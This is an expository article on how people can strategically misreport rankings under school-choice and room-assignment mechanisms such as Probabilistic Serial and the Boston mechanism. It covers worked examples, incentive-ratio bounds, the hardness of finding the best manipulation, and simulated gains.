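# Do people manipulate assignment mechanisms optimally? Experiments on strategic reporting and bounded rationality

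## What would it mean to manipulate a mechanism optimally?

An assignment mechanism is a rule that uses people's rankings of items to allocate those items without money. Cities use such rules to assign school places, and universities use them to assign rooms and courses. Nobody can check whether a ranking is honest. Under some mechanisms, a false ranking can never help the person who submits it, but under many of those in use it sometimes can. *Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) lists several examples, including variants of the Boston school choice mechanism in Minneapolis and Seattle, a rule for campus housing at MIT, and the course draft at Harvard Business School. Designers accept this partly because theorists have proved that a mechanism under which false rankings never help cannot achieve certain combinations of efficiency and fairness.

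How much the weakness matters depends on what people do with it. Theorists usually assume a perfect manipulator, who knows everybody else's ranking and computes the best response. Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, bounded what such a person could gain under one prominent mechanism. They argued that real people would gain much less, citing Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014), *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, as showing that humans do not manipulate it optimally. That is plausible, but it could mean several things that a school district would want to tell apart: people may stay honest when a false ranking would help them, submit false rankings that change nothing, or submit false rankings that backfire.

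### Rankings, lotteries and best responses

In the standard model, which economists call the assignment problem, each of several people receives one of several items. Each person has a true ranking of the items, without ties, and submits a ranking to the mechanism. The submitted ranking is ordinal, so it shows the order of the items but not how strongly the person prefers one to another. A student who loves school A and only tolerates school B can submit the same ranking as a student who barely prefers A to B.

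Many mechanisms use chance to settle competing claims, so what a person faces is a lottery, a probability of getting each item. An order alone is often not enough to choose between two lotteries. Economists therefore assign each item a utility, a number for how much it is worth to the person, and assume that people prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility:

expected utility of a report = sum over all items of (utility of the item × probability of getting it after that report)

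A three-in-four chance of an item worth 1, with something worthless otherwise, comes to 0.75.

A misreport is any submitted ranking that differs from the true one. It counts as a manipulation only if it raises the reporter's expected utility, given what the others report. The best response is the report that maximizes that expected utility, and it may well be the true ranking.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if the truth is always a best response. In Mennle and Seuken's formal definition, no misreport may be better than the truth for any person, whatever the others report and whatever utilities consistent with the true ranking the person has. Someone facing a strategy-proof mechanism can ignore what everyone else reports. To find a best response in any other mechanism, she has to know or guess what the others will submit and then work out which lottery she would get from each ranking she could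 submit. There are six possible rankings of three items and more than 3.6 million of ten.

### Four mechanisms

Random Serial Dictatorship (RSD) draws an order of the people at random, and each person in turn receives the highest-ranked remaining item on their list. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, call it random priority. It is strategy-proof because a person's ranking affects neither when their turn comes nor what earlier people have taken. The ranking only determines which of the remaining items they receive, so a false ranking can't get them a better item than a true one.

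Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed Probabilistic Serial (PS) as an alternative. PS is not strategy-proof, but its attraction is what they call ordinal efficiency, which means that, judged by the submitted rankings, no other set of lotteries would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Aziz and Brandl (2022) describe how it works. At time 0, everyone starts "eating" their favourite item at the same speed, at which one person alone would finish an item in one unit of time. When an item runs out, the people eating it switch to the best remaining item on their lists. The time a person has spent on an item becomes their probability of getting it. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some lottery over allocations of whole items gives everyone exactly these probabilities.

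Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, found serious shortcomings in existing school choice plans, including the Boston mechanism. Under this mechanism, every student first applies to the school at the top of her list. Schools admit applicants in order of priority, which may depend on siblings or distance, with ties broken at random, and these admissions are final. Students without a place then apply to their second choice, if it has seats left, and so on down the list. *The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, explains that a student who misses her first choice may find that others have filled her later choices by ranking them first. Suppose a student values school A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. She has top priority at B and an even chance at A, and both schools will fill up in the first round. If she truthfully ranks A first, she gets A or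 C with equal probability, for an expected utility of 0.5. If she ranks B first, she is certain to get B, for a utility of 0.9.

Deferred Acceptance (DA) uses the same lists and priorities but keeps every admission provisional until the applications stop. A school compares new applicants with the students it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists. The student in the example can safely put A first, because if A rejects her, she applies to B and displaces a student with lower priority. Reporting truthfully gives her a half chance of A and a half chance of B, for an expected payoff of 0.95. DA is strategy-proof for students, provided they may rank every school.

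### A manipulation worked by hand

Bogomolnaia and Moulin used an example with three people and three items to show that PS can be manipulated, and later papers have reused the example under various labels. Person 1's true ranking is b, a, c, person 2's is a, b, c, and person 3's is a, c, b. In Wang and colleagues' version, person 1 values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0. Persons 2 and 3 report truthfully throughout.

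Suppose first that person 1 also tells the truth. She starts on b alone while the other two share a. They finish a at time 1/2, when she has eaten half of b. Person 2 then joins her at b, and person 3 turns to c. Persons 1 and 2 finish b at time 3/4. Person 3 has eaten a quarter of c by then, so all three split the other three-quarters and finish at time 1. Person 1 ends up with a 3/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c, which gives her an expected utility of 0.75.

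If person 1 instead reports a, b, c, all three people start on a and finish it at time 1/3. Persons 1 and 2 then move on to b, which is still whole and lasts them until 5/6, while person 3 eats half of c. The three share the remaining half of c, getting a sixth each. Person 1 ends up with a 1/3 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c, worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80. She gains because neither of the others would start on b until a was gone, so she could take a third of a, which she likes almost as much as her favourite, b, and still find b whole afterwards.

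The same procedure gives the lottery for each of the other four rankings that she could submit.

| Report by person 1 | Chance of b | Chance of a | Chance of c | Expected utility | Difference from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (truth) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.75 | – |
| b, c, a | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
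| c, a, b | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| c, b, a | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Whether a, b, c beats the truth depends on the utilities. Writing a, b and c for what the items are worth to person 1, the misreport pays if

a/3 + b/2 + c/6 > 3b/4 + c/4

Multiplying both sides by 12 and collecting terms leaves 4a > 3b + c. When c is worth nothing, a must be worth more than three-quarters of b. The utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 meet this condition, but if a were worth only 0.6 instead of 0.9, the misreport would yield 0.70 and the truth would be the best response. The condition also holds for the utilities 7, 6 and 0 that Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) used for the same example in *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, where the misreport raises person 1's expected utility from 5.25 to 5.5. Mennle and Seuken found that the three-quarters threshold holds in general for PS with three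 people and three items, so anyone whose second choice is worth no more than three-quarters of their first, and whose last choice is worth nothing, should tell the truth whatever the others report.

The threshold exists because the misreport raises person 1's chance of getting one of her two good items from 3/4 to 5/6 but cuts her chance of getting the best one from 3/4 to 1/2. When there are no more items than people, no misreport under PS is better for every set of utilities consistent with the true ranking. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved this property, which is called weak strategy-proofness. So the rankings alone are not enough to establish that person 1 should misreport.

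She also needs to know what the others will report. If persons 2 and 3 shared her ranking b, a, c, reporting truthfully would give her a third of each item, worth 0.63, while reporting a, b, c would give her 0.60. This is why Aziz and colleagues note that a person who has no information about the others, and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, should report truthfully. Her best report also depends on the mechanism. Under RSD with the original three rankings, truthful reporting gives person 1 a 5/6 chance of b, worth 0.83. Reporting a, b, c gives her the same lottery as under PS, worth 0.80, so the misreport that gains her 0.05 under PS loses her 0.03 under RSD.

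### What an experimenter can see in a report

An experimenter who puts a participant in person 1's seat gets back one of six rankings, and it can mean one of four things.

If the participant reports a, b, c, she has found the best response. Part of the resulting loss falls on person 3, whose chance of getting his favourite item drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

If she reports b, a, c, she has told the truth when a misreport would have been better for her. We cannot tell why from the form. She may have seen the manipulation and disliked the idea of misreporting, or she may never have looked for one.

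The report b, c, a is a misreport that has no effect. Item a is gone by the time person 1 has finished b, so the order in which she lists a and c makes no difference to anyone. A count of dishonest rankings would still include this report.

The three remaining rankings are harmful misreports. Putting the worthless item first looks like confusion or carelessness. The ranking a, c, b is more interesting because its first entry is correct. Someone who ranks a first because it is contested has understood half of the problem. If she then puts the other two items in the wrong order, she loses 0.28, more than five times what the correct manipulation would have gained her.

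Which of these groups a ranking belongs to depends on the participant's utilities, which nobody observes in real school choice. Laboratory experiments largely solve this problem by paying a fixed sum for each item, but attitudes to risk can still matter. Suppose the payments are 1 for b, 0.7 for a and nothing for c. In expected money, the misreport a, b, c yields 0.73 and the truth yields 0.75, so an experimenter who treats money as utility would record a small mistake. But if a participant is risk-averse and her utility is the square root of the money, a is worth about 0.84 to her and the misreport yields 0.78, which makes it her best response.

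In the three-person example, only one misreport beats the truth, so a participant who gains by misreporting has manipulated optimally. With more items, several misreports can beat the truth by different amounts, and a participant may find one that helps without finding the best.

### The share of the available gain

The available gain is the expected utility of the best response minus that of the truth, 0.05 in the example. It gives a natural yardstick for how well a person manipulates:

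share captured = (utility of the actual report − utility of the truth) ÷ (utility of the best response − utility of the truth)

The best response scores 1. The truth scores 0, and so does a misreport without effect. Harmful misreports score below zero.

The simpler statistic is the rate of truth-telling, the percentage of participants who submit their true ranking. This rate alone doesn't measure how close people come to the optimum. Imagine three groups of a hundred people, all in person 1's position, each with a truth-telling rate of 60%. In the first group, the other forty people report a, b, c, and the group captures 40% of the available gain. In the second, the forty report b, c, a, and the group captures none of it. In the third, they report a, c, b, and the average member ends up 0.11 worse off than if everyone had been honest, a loss of more than twice the available gain.

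A high rate of truthful reporting is no easier to interpret. If a is worth 0.6 to everyone, a hundred people who all report truthfully have behaved exactly as optimal manipulators would, but if a is worth 0.9, they have all missed the gain available from misreporting.

Counting best responses is better, but it also has faults. It can credit luck, since someone who picked one of the six rankings at random would hit the best response one time in six, yet would average only 0.54, far less than honest reporting earns. The count can also be too harsh. Mennle, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Local Manipulation Strategies in Assignment Mechanisms*, studied simple strategies that search for improvements step by step. They proved that such strategies can miss the best response, but found in large simulations that the strategies come close to the optimum almost all the time. A person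 who searched this way could often fail a strict test of optimality and still get nearly the highest possible payoff.

The share can also make ordinary errors look enormous when the available gain is small, because it divides by that gain. In the example, putting c first scores minus 10. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026), a paper on sharing out tasks among workers, uses a steadier scale, expressing the possible gain as a percentage of the distance between a worker's best and worst possible welfare. If person 1's best case is b for certain and her worst is c for certain, the available gain is 5% of that distance and the loss from putting c first is 50%. Another option is to divide best-response utility by truthful utility, which gives 1.07 here. The mechanism's incentive ratio is the largest value this quotient can take across all cases.

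Under a strategy-proof mechanism, the available gain from misreporting is zero, so the share of it that a person captures is undefined. A misreport either changes nothing or leaves the person worse off, but researchers can still measure how often people misreport and how much they lose by it.

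## How much could a perfect manipulator gain?

The usual way to put a ceiling on manipulation is the incentive ratio, which Chen, Deng and Zhang introduced in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?* (2011). It is the highest value that a person's best-response utility divided by her truthful utility can approach in any case at all, with everyone else's reports held fixed:

incentive ratio = supremum over all u and R of [max over her reports of u(report, R)] ÷ u(truth, R)

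Here u stands for her utilities and R for the others' reports, and the supremum is also taken over every number of people and items. A strategy-proof mechanism has a ratio of 1. If the ratio is 2, misreporting can at most double a person's utility.

Under this definition, the manipulator acts alone and nobody reacts to what she does. She knows every ranking the others have submitted, though those rankings may themselves be misreports, since the formula contains only what the others report. She can compute her best response however hard that is, and she faces the situation that suits her best, however unlikely. Most of these assumptions increase her calculated gain, but the assumption that she acts alone may lower it, because a group might achieve more.

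The ratio also depends on where the utility scale sets zero. In the three-person example, person 1's ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.07. Suppose each item were worth 1 more to her. She would face the same choice, because she always receives one item, but her ratio would drop to 1.80 ÷ 1.75, or about 1.03. The ratio is therefore meaningful only once we have fixed a zero, such as the value of getting nothing.

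### The bound of 3/2 for Probabilistic Serial

Wang and colleagues proved that the incentive ratio of PS is 3/2 when there are at least as many people as items, so someone who gets a utility of 0.6 by telling the truth can never get more than 0.9 by misreporting. Their proof bounds how long the items she wants could last, mostly without working out her best response.

They first narrow down her utilities. PS uses only rankings, so changing her utilities without changing their order doesn't affect any lottery. Consider her chance of getting her favourite item, her chance of getting one of her top two, and so on down the list. Her expected utility is a weighted sum of these chances, where each weight is the drop in utility from one item to the next. A misreport multiplies each chance by some factor, and it can't multiply the whole sum by more than the largest of these factors. The most favourable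 utilities therefore put nearly all the weight on a single term, which means they are close to 1 for her top few items and close to 0 for the rest.

In the three-person example, the misreport a, b, c raises person 1's chance of getting either b or a by a factor of 10/9, which is the largest such factor. So with these rankings the ratio can't exceed 1.11, and it reaches that only if she is almost indifferent between b and a.

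The good items are those worth nearly 1 to her. Her utility is the time she spends eating them. If she tells the truth, she eats good items from the start until the last one runs out at time T, so her utility is T. If she misreports, she still can't eat faster than anyone else, so her utility is at most the time at which the good items run out.

The next step is a lemma that if some people stop eating for a while, no item runs out earlier than it otherwise would. This is not obvious, because a pause changes which items the remaining people turn to. Suppose the lemma were false, and let x be the first item of which less is left with the pause than without it. Then somebody must be eating x with the pause but another item, y, without it. Since x is still available without the pause, this person must rank y above x. But then y must already have run out with the pause while some of it was left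 without the pause, so x was not the first such item.

Wang and colleagues pause the manipulator for the whole process, so she never eats. Let T* be the time at which the good items run out in this case. By the lemma, they run out no later than T* whatever she reports, so her utility can't exceed T*. The theorem follows if T* is at most (3/2)T, and whether this bound holds depends on T.

Suppose T is below 1/2. Two people need at least half a unit of time to finish an item, so at least two others must be eating each good item with her when it runs out. Without her, they would have to eat her share too. If she spent time t on the item, this would take them at most t/2 longer. The delays over all the good items add up to at most T/2, so T* is at most 3T/2.

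If T is 2/3 or more, there is no need to compare finishing times. With at least as many people as items, all eating ends by time 1, so her utility can't exceed 1, which is at most 3/2 times T. The three-person example falls under this case because T is 3/4. Without person 1, item b would last until time 3/2, so T* is twice T and the first argument would fail.

The hard case is T between 1/2 and 2/3. There may be a good item, x, that she finishes with only one other person, person 2. Person 2 has been eating for less than 2/3 of a unit of time and so has eaten less than 2/3 of x, which means she has eaten more than 1/3 of it. Eating that much of two such items would take her past T, so there can be at most one. Without her, person 2 might have to eat her whole share of x alone, which would take as long as she had spent on it.

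Let t1, t2 and t3 be the time she spends on good items before x, on x, and after x when she tells the truth. Wang and colleagues look at the process without her at time 3t1/2 + t2 + 2t3. If a third person has joined person 2 at x by then, the two of them share the extra work, and some bookkeeping shows that T* stays within 3/2 of T. If nobody has joined, T* can be larger, but the manipulator can't make full use of it. All the other good items have gone by that time, and at most t2 − 2t3 of x remains. Person 2 is still eating it, so she can get at most half of what is left. Her utility is therefore at most

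(3t1/2 + t2 + 2t3) + (t2 − 2t3)/2 = 3t1/2 + 3t2/2 + t3

which is no more than 3/2 of T.

### An example that approaches the bound

Wang and colleagues constructed a family of examples to show that no smaller number would work. In the example with ten people and ten items, persons 1 and 2 both rank the items from 1 to 10. The other eight people rank items 2 to 10 in order and put item 1 last. Person 1 values items 1 to 4 at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing.

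If person 1 tells the truth, she shares item 1 with person 2 until time 1/2. By then the other eight have eaten items 2, 3 and 4, so her utility is 1/2. Suppose she instead reports 2, 3, 4, 1 and then the rest. Nine people now share items 2, 3 and 4, so she has a ninth of each by time 1/3. She then moves to item 1. Person 2 has eaten only a third of it, and she gets half of the remaining two-thirds. Her utility is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so the ratio is 4/3.

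For an even number of people n, the ratio in this family is 3(n − 2) ÷ [2(n − 1)]. It is about 1.48 for a hundred people and approaches 3/2 as n grows, without ever reaching it.

Wang and colleagues call the example "rather pathological" because they constructed it artificially. Eight of the ten people submit the same ranking, which puts last the item that person 1 and her only rival rank first. Person 1 values four items almost equally and has no interest in the other six. She also has to be sure that nobody else will take item 1 before she returns for it. In the three-person example, she gains 7% rather than something closer to 50% because she can take only one other item before returning to her favourite, and she cares which of the two she gets. When Wang and colleagues drew rankings at random, the average gains were also far below the bound.

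### More items than people, and more than one manipulator

The bound of 3/2 fails when there are more items than people, as when heirs divide an estate. Each person can then receive several items or parts of items. *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) gives an example with two people and three items. Person 1 values the items at 1, almost 1, and 0. Person 2 likes the second item best, then the third, then the first. If both tell the truth, each eats all of their favourite item and they split the third, so person 1 gets a utility of 1. If person 1 instead ranks the second item first, she eats half of it and then all of the first item while person 2 eats the third, which gives her a utility of almost 1.5.

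The misreport swaps half of her worst item for half of her second-best, and she loses nothing else, so she gains whatever her utilities are, as long as they match her ranking. Under PS, no misreport can guarantee such a gain when there are no more items than people.

Li and colleagues proved that the incentive ratio for n people and any number of items is exactly 2 − 1/2^(n−1). It is 1.5 for two people, 1.75 for three and above 1.99 for eight. Their worst case has 2n items, each person has a different favourite, and the manipulator values all n favourites. If she is honest, she eats her own favourite while the others eat theirs, and gets 1. If she leaves hers for later, she can take half of person 2's favourite, then a quarter of person 3's, an eighth of person 4's, and so on. Her own favourite is still whole when she gets to it because everyone else ranks it last.

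To derive the upper bound, Li and colleagues assume that the manipulator keeps the share she would get by reporting truthfully and can also compete for what the others had eaten by time T. They use a linear program to show that her total is at most 2 − 1/2^(n−1) times her truthful share. Wang and colleagues, joined by Haoqiang Huang, independently reached a slightly looser bound of 2 in the 2024 journal version of their paper.

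Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, studied people who manipulate together and found that a coalition of c people under PS can, in the worst case, multiply every member's utility by almost c + 1. Two people who coordinate their rankings might both nearly triple their utility. The single-person bound therefore applies to university room allocation only if students don't coordinate their rankings.

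### Incentive ratios of other rules

Chen and colleagues devised the ratio for Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets report their utilities and a market maker computes prices. At these prices everything sells, and each buyer gets the bundle with the highest reported utility that he can afford. They first studied Leontief utilities, where goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets*, Chen, Deng and colleagues added linear utilities, where the values of goods add up, and Cobb-Douglas utilities, where a buyer spends a fixed share of his budget on each good.

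Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, give a Cobb-Douglas example with two buyers who have equal budgets. The first wants to spend three-quarters of his money on good y, and the second wants to spend three-quarters of hers on good x. If the first buyer claims to want both goods equally, y becomes cheaper and x more expensive. He ends up with slightly less y and much more x, and his utility rises by 3%, from 0.570 to 0.586. The largest possible gain in this kind of market is 44.5%.

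Other researchers have since applied the ratio to rules for dividing things fairly. *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond* (Tao and Yang, 2023) studies round robin, in which people take turns choosing one whole item. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) studies maximum Nash welfare, which selects the allocation with the largest product of everyone's utilities, including for "cakes". These are divisible things whose parts differ, such as land, so people can also misreport where the valuable part begins. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) covers markets in which people arrive with goods instead of money.

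| Rule and setting | Incentive ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PS, at least as many people as items | 3/2 | Wang and colleagues |
| PS, n people and any number of items | 2 − 1/2^(n−1) | Li and colleagues |
| Fisher market, linear or Leontief utilities | 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Fisher market, Cobb-Douglas utilities | about 1.445 | Chen and colleagues |
| Exchange economy, Leontief or Cobb-Douglas utilities | no upper limit | *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* |
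| Round robin, values of items add up | 2 | Tao and Yang |
| Maximum Nash welfare, divisible items or cake | 2 | Bei and colleagues |
| Envy-free cake cutting, best known rule for two people | 4/3 | Bei and colleagues |
| Envy-free cake cutting, each of n people gets one connected piece | grows in proportion to n | Bei and colleagues |

The factor of 2 recurs partly because some of these rules are closely related. Maximum Nash welfare with divisible items gives the same result as a Fisher market with equal budgets. PS is a continuous version of round robin, and Huang and colleagues made this connection precise by cutting each item into a huge number of equal pieces and letting people pick them in turn. The rules still differ when people collude. Under Nash welfare, at least one member of a coalition of any size gains at most a factor of 2.

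Lowering the ratio usually means giving up some fairness or welfare. Tao and Yang proved that the ratio is at least 1.5 for any rule that assigns whole items and meets a common standard of fairness, that nobody envies another person's bundle once we remove some single item from it. Bei and colleagues showed that, for any c between 0 and 1, a rule can lower the ratio to 2^(1−c) while guaranteeing each person a fraction e^(−c) of what she would get under maximum Nash welfare. At c = 1 the rule is strategy-proof, but it guarantees each person only 37% of that amount.

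The ratio has no upper bound under the Boston mechanism. Take the student from the earlier Boston example, but suppose her chance at school A is only one in a hundred. Ranking A first then gives her an expected utility of 0.01, while ranking B first, where she has top priority, still gives her 0.9, which is 90 times as much. The ratio rises further as her chance at A falls. Neither PS nor the Boston mechanism is strategy-proof, but a perfect manipulator can gain far more under Boston.

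### Other ways to be almost strategy-proof

The simplest alternative to a ratio for relaxing strategy-proofness is an additive bound, often called approximate strategy-proofness. With everyone's utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a mechanism meets the bound ε if no one can ever gain more than ε by misreporting.

The 3/2 theorem implies an additive bound for PS. With at least as many people as items, the manipulator's utility can't exceed 1 or 1.5 times her truthful utility, so she gains at most 1/3. An additive bound doesn't imply a bound on the ratio. For example, an additive bound of 0.05 would allow someone who gets 0.01 from the truth to get 0.06, six times as much. The ratio is therefore the stricter test for people whom the mechanism serves badly, but it can be large even when the gain is small. In one of the Leontief markets that Chen and colleagues use to show that their bound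 is tight, a buyer with a tiny budget raises his utility by a factor of 1.95, but only from about 0.040 to 0.078 on a scale where owning everything is worth about 1, so his gain is within an additive bound of 0.04.

Partial strategyproofness, a concept Mennle and Seuken proposed, guarantees only some people that they can't gain by misreporting. It measures each person's utilities relative to her worst item, which counts as zero. For a given number r between 0 and 1, telling the truth must be a best response, whatever the others report, for anyone who values each item at most r times as much as the one she ranks just above it. The largest r for which this holds measures how close the mechanism comes to strategy-proofness.

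For PS with three people and three items, that number is 3/4, the threshold from the worked example. Mennle and Seuken showed that PS is partially strategyproof, which is a stronger property than the weak strategy-proofness that Bogomolnaia and Moulin had proved. This fits well with the 3/2 theorem, because partial strategyproofness doesn't cover people who barely distinguish between neighbouring items on their list. The first step of Wang and colleagues' proof shows that the largest proportional gains go to these people. Neither result shows how many of them there are.

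Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish consider a manipulator who doesn't know the others' reports and treats them as independent draws from a probability distribution in which every report is possible. They call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if, for any such distribution and any ε > 0, telling the truth gives her an expected payoff within ε of the best she could get once the market is large enough.

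PS passes this test. If a university has hundreds of identical rooms of each type, one student hardly affects when any type runs out, so she can't create the openings that person 1 exploited. Wang and colleagues cite a related result by Che and Kojima (2010), that the incentive problem of PS vanishes as the number of copies of each item grows. The worst case that Wang and colleagues found gets worse as the number of people grows, but it has only one copy of each item and a manipulator who knows everything. Fisher markets show the same contrast. The ratio for Leontief markets is the same for two buyers as for a million, yet Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, found that a buyer's gain shrinks to zero under a large-market assumption.

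The Boston mechanism fails the test. The student with a poor chance at A needs only a rough idea of how popular each school is. She doesn't have to influence anyone else's admission or know anyone's exact ranking, and her gain stays the same when students and seats are added in proportion. The concept is limited in practice because it doesn't specify a size at which a market counts as large. A city with 500 applicants can't tell from the definition alone whether the remaining gain is 0.001 or 0.1.

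## How hard is the best manipulation to find, and how large is it usually?

The bounds assume a manipulator who can always work out her best response. Aziz and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard under PS, even for someone who knows everyone else's ranking. Deciding whether any false report would get her a better result than the truth is also NP-hard. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

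The proof encodes a logic puzzle as an assignment problem. To solve the puzzle, someone must set variables to true or false so that every clause on a list holds. A clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The assignment problem has one round for each variable. In each round the manipulator chooses which of two items to eat first, and her choice represents true or false. She values the two items almost equally, but her choice gives some of the other people a head start of 1/9 of a unit of time. A prize item comes last, and she must eat at least 25/27 of it to reach her target utility. If her choices leave any clause unsatisfied, three people with a head start reach the prize too early and she falls short. Anyone who could always find her best ranking quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

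This construction needs many people, many items and utilities that shrink exponentially from one round to the next, so it tells us little about a student ranking five rooms. She has only 120 possible rankings, and if she knows what the others will submit, a computer can run the eating procedure on all of them in an instant. With twenty items, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, which would take some 77,000 years to check at a million per second. Even then she may not need the best ranking, since the step-by-step strategies that Mennle and colleagues simulated usually came close to it. With pen and paper, even 120 runs of the procedure would take a long afternoon, a difficulty unrelated to NP-hardness.

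The difficulty also depends on what the manipulator wants. Aziz and colleagues found a fast method for manipulators with lexicographic preferences, who care first about their chance of getting their favourite item, use their chance of getting the second only to break ties, and so on down the list. The method builds the manipulator's reported ranking by adding one item at a time, starting with her favourite. It places each new item where she has the greatest chance of getting it without reducing her chance of getting any item she prefers. With n people and m items, the number of steps grows no faster than nm³.

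When there are no more items than people, such a person doesn't need the method, because reporting truthfully is already her best response. In the three-person example, no report gives person 1 more than the truthful 3/4 chance of b. With more items than people, she can gain by misreporting. Suppose two people share six items. Person 1 ranks them from 1 to 6, and person 2 ranks them 3, 6, 4, 5, 1, 2. If person 1 is honest, she gets all of items 1 and 2, half of 4 and half of 5. If she reports 3, 1, 4, 2 and then the rest, she still gets all of 1 and 2, but gets half of 3 instead of half of 5. She can leave her two favourites for later because person 2 ranks them last. With two people, this lexicographic best response also maximizes expected utility, whatever her utilities are.

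### Taking turns

Aziz and colleagues proved the result for two people by cutting each item in half and letting them take turns picking halves. People also commonly take turns to share out whole items. A picking sequence such as ABBA sets the order of turns, and the mechanism gives the person whose turn it is the highest-ranked item left on their list.

Bouveret and Lang showed in *Manipulating picking sequences* how person A can find her best response to a single opponent, B, whose ranking she knows. She can secure a set of items only if, for every number k, she has at least as many of the first k turns as the set has items among B's top k. To build her set, she goes down her own ranking and adds each item that she can secure along with those already added. She then picks the items in the order B ranks them, because B would take the higher-ranked ones sooner.

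In one example, A and B take turns picking from twelve items, with A going first. A ranks the items from 1 to 12, and B ranks them 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, 10, 8, 11, 1, 9, 7, 12. If A picks honestly, she gets items 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. She can't get both 2 and 3, because they are B's top two and she has only one of the first two turns. Her best set is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which she gets by picking 2, 5, 4, 8, 1 and 7 in that order. This gives her item 5 instead of item 9. She can safely leave her favourite until her fifth turn because B ranks it ninth. She needs to know only the two rankings to find this manipulation.

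The method can fail with two opponents, although Bouveret and Lang believed that it worked for any number. Both later helped write the correction, *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues, 2016), which has a counterexample with three people and four items. Persons 1 and 3 rank the items a, b, c, d, person 2 ranks them c, d, a, b, and person 1 has the first and last of the four turns. If person 1 reports truthfully, she gets a and d. If she reports c, b, a, d, she gets c and b. If the items are worth 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 to her, the misreport raises her total from 4.1 to 5, but if a were worth 6, she should tell the truth. With three people, the best report can therefore depend on how much she values each item as well as how everyone ranks them. The correction also includes a proof that finding the best response to a picking sequence is NP-hard in general.

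The best manipulation is easier to find when the number of people is fixed. For this case, Xiao and Ling (2019), in *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of items. They also proved that, for any picking sequence, truthful reporting gives a person at least half the value of the best response.

### What person 1 would have to know

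All these methods take the others' reports as given. In the three-person example, person 1 can easily compare all six rankings, but she can still choose the wrong one if she mispredicts what the others will report.

Recall that she values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0, and that the misreport a, b, c gains her 0.05 when the others rank a, b, c and a, c, b. Suppose she thinks they might instead rank b, a, c and b, c, a, so that b is the contested item. In that case the truth gives her a 1/3 chance of b and a 1/2 chance of a, worth 0.78. The misreport gives her no chance of b and a 3/4 chance of a, worth 0.675. She would lose about 0.11, more than twice what she hoped to gain. If p is the probability she puts on the original rankings, the misreport pays only if

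0.05p > 0.108(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 13/19, or about 68%.

If she knows nothing about the others' rankings and treats all 36 combinations as equally likely, she should tell the truth. Her chance of getting an item then depends only on where she lists it. The eating procedure gives her on average a 66% chance of the item she lists first, 24% of the second and 11% of the last, so she does best by listing them in her true order of preference. Truthful reporting gives her 0.870 on average, compared with 0.828 for always reporting a, b, c.

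If she learned both rankings before every decision and always responded optimally, her average would rise from 0.870 to 0.875, because the misreport beats the truth in only 4 of the 36 combinations, by 0.05 each time. A person who had to spend any real effort finding out the rankings might reasonably not bother.

Uncertainty also makes the best report harder to compute. With ten people and five items, she still has only 120 reports to compare, but the other nine people can submit about 5 × 10¹⁸ combinations of rankings. She would have to estimate her chances from a sample of those combinations or from a rough idea of which items are popular.

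### Simulated gains

Wang and colleagues simulated larger markets in which the manipulator does know everything. Each market had equal numbers of people and items, from 8 to 20 of each, and they generated 10,000 sets of random rankings for each size. As in their worst case, the manipulator valued between two and six items at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. They tried every order of the items she wanted (at most 720) and divided the highest utility she could get by her utility from reporting truthfully. The average ratio was between 1.02 and 1.06, rising with the size of the market and falling with the number of items she wanted.

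*Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms Under Various Preferences* (Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, 2017) measured how often someone could gain by manipulating PS, rather than how much she could gain. Its finding that PS is "almost 99% manipulable" in all but the smallest markets is therefore compatible with a gain of a few percent. The figure is the share of preference profiles (sets of rankings, one for each person) in which at least one person could gain under at least one set of utilities that fits her ranking. The paper also counted the profiles in which someone could gain whatever her utilities were.

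| People | Items | Someone gains under some utilities | Someone gains under any utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 72% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 0% |
| 7 | 7 | 99% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 95% | 53% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 49% |
| 3 | 10 | 100% | 94% |

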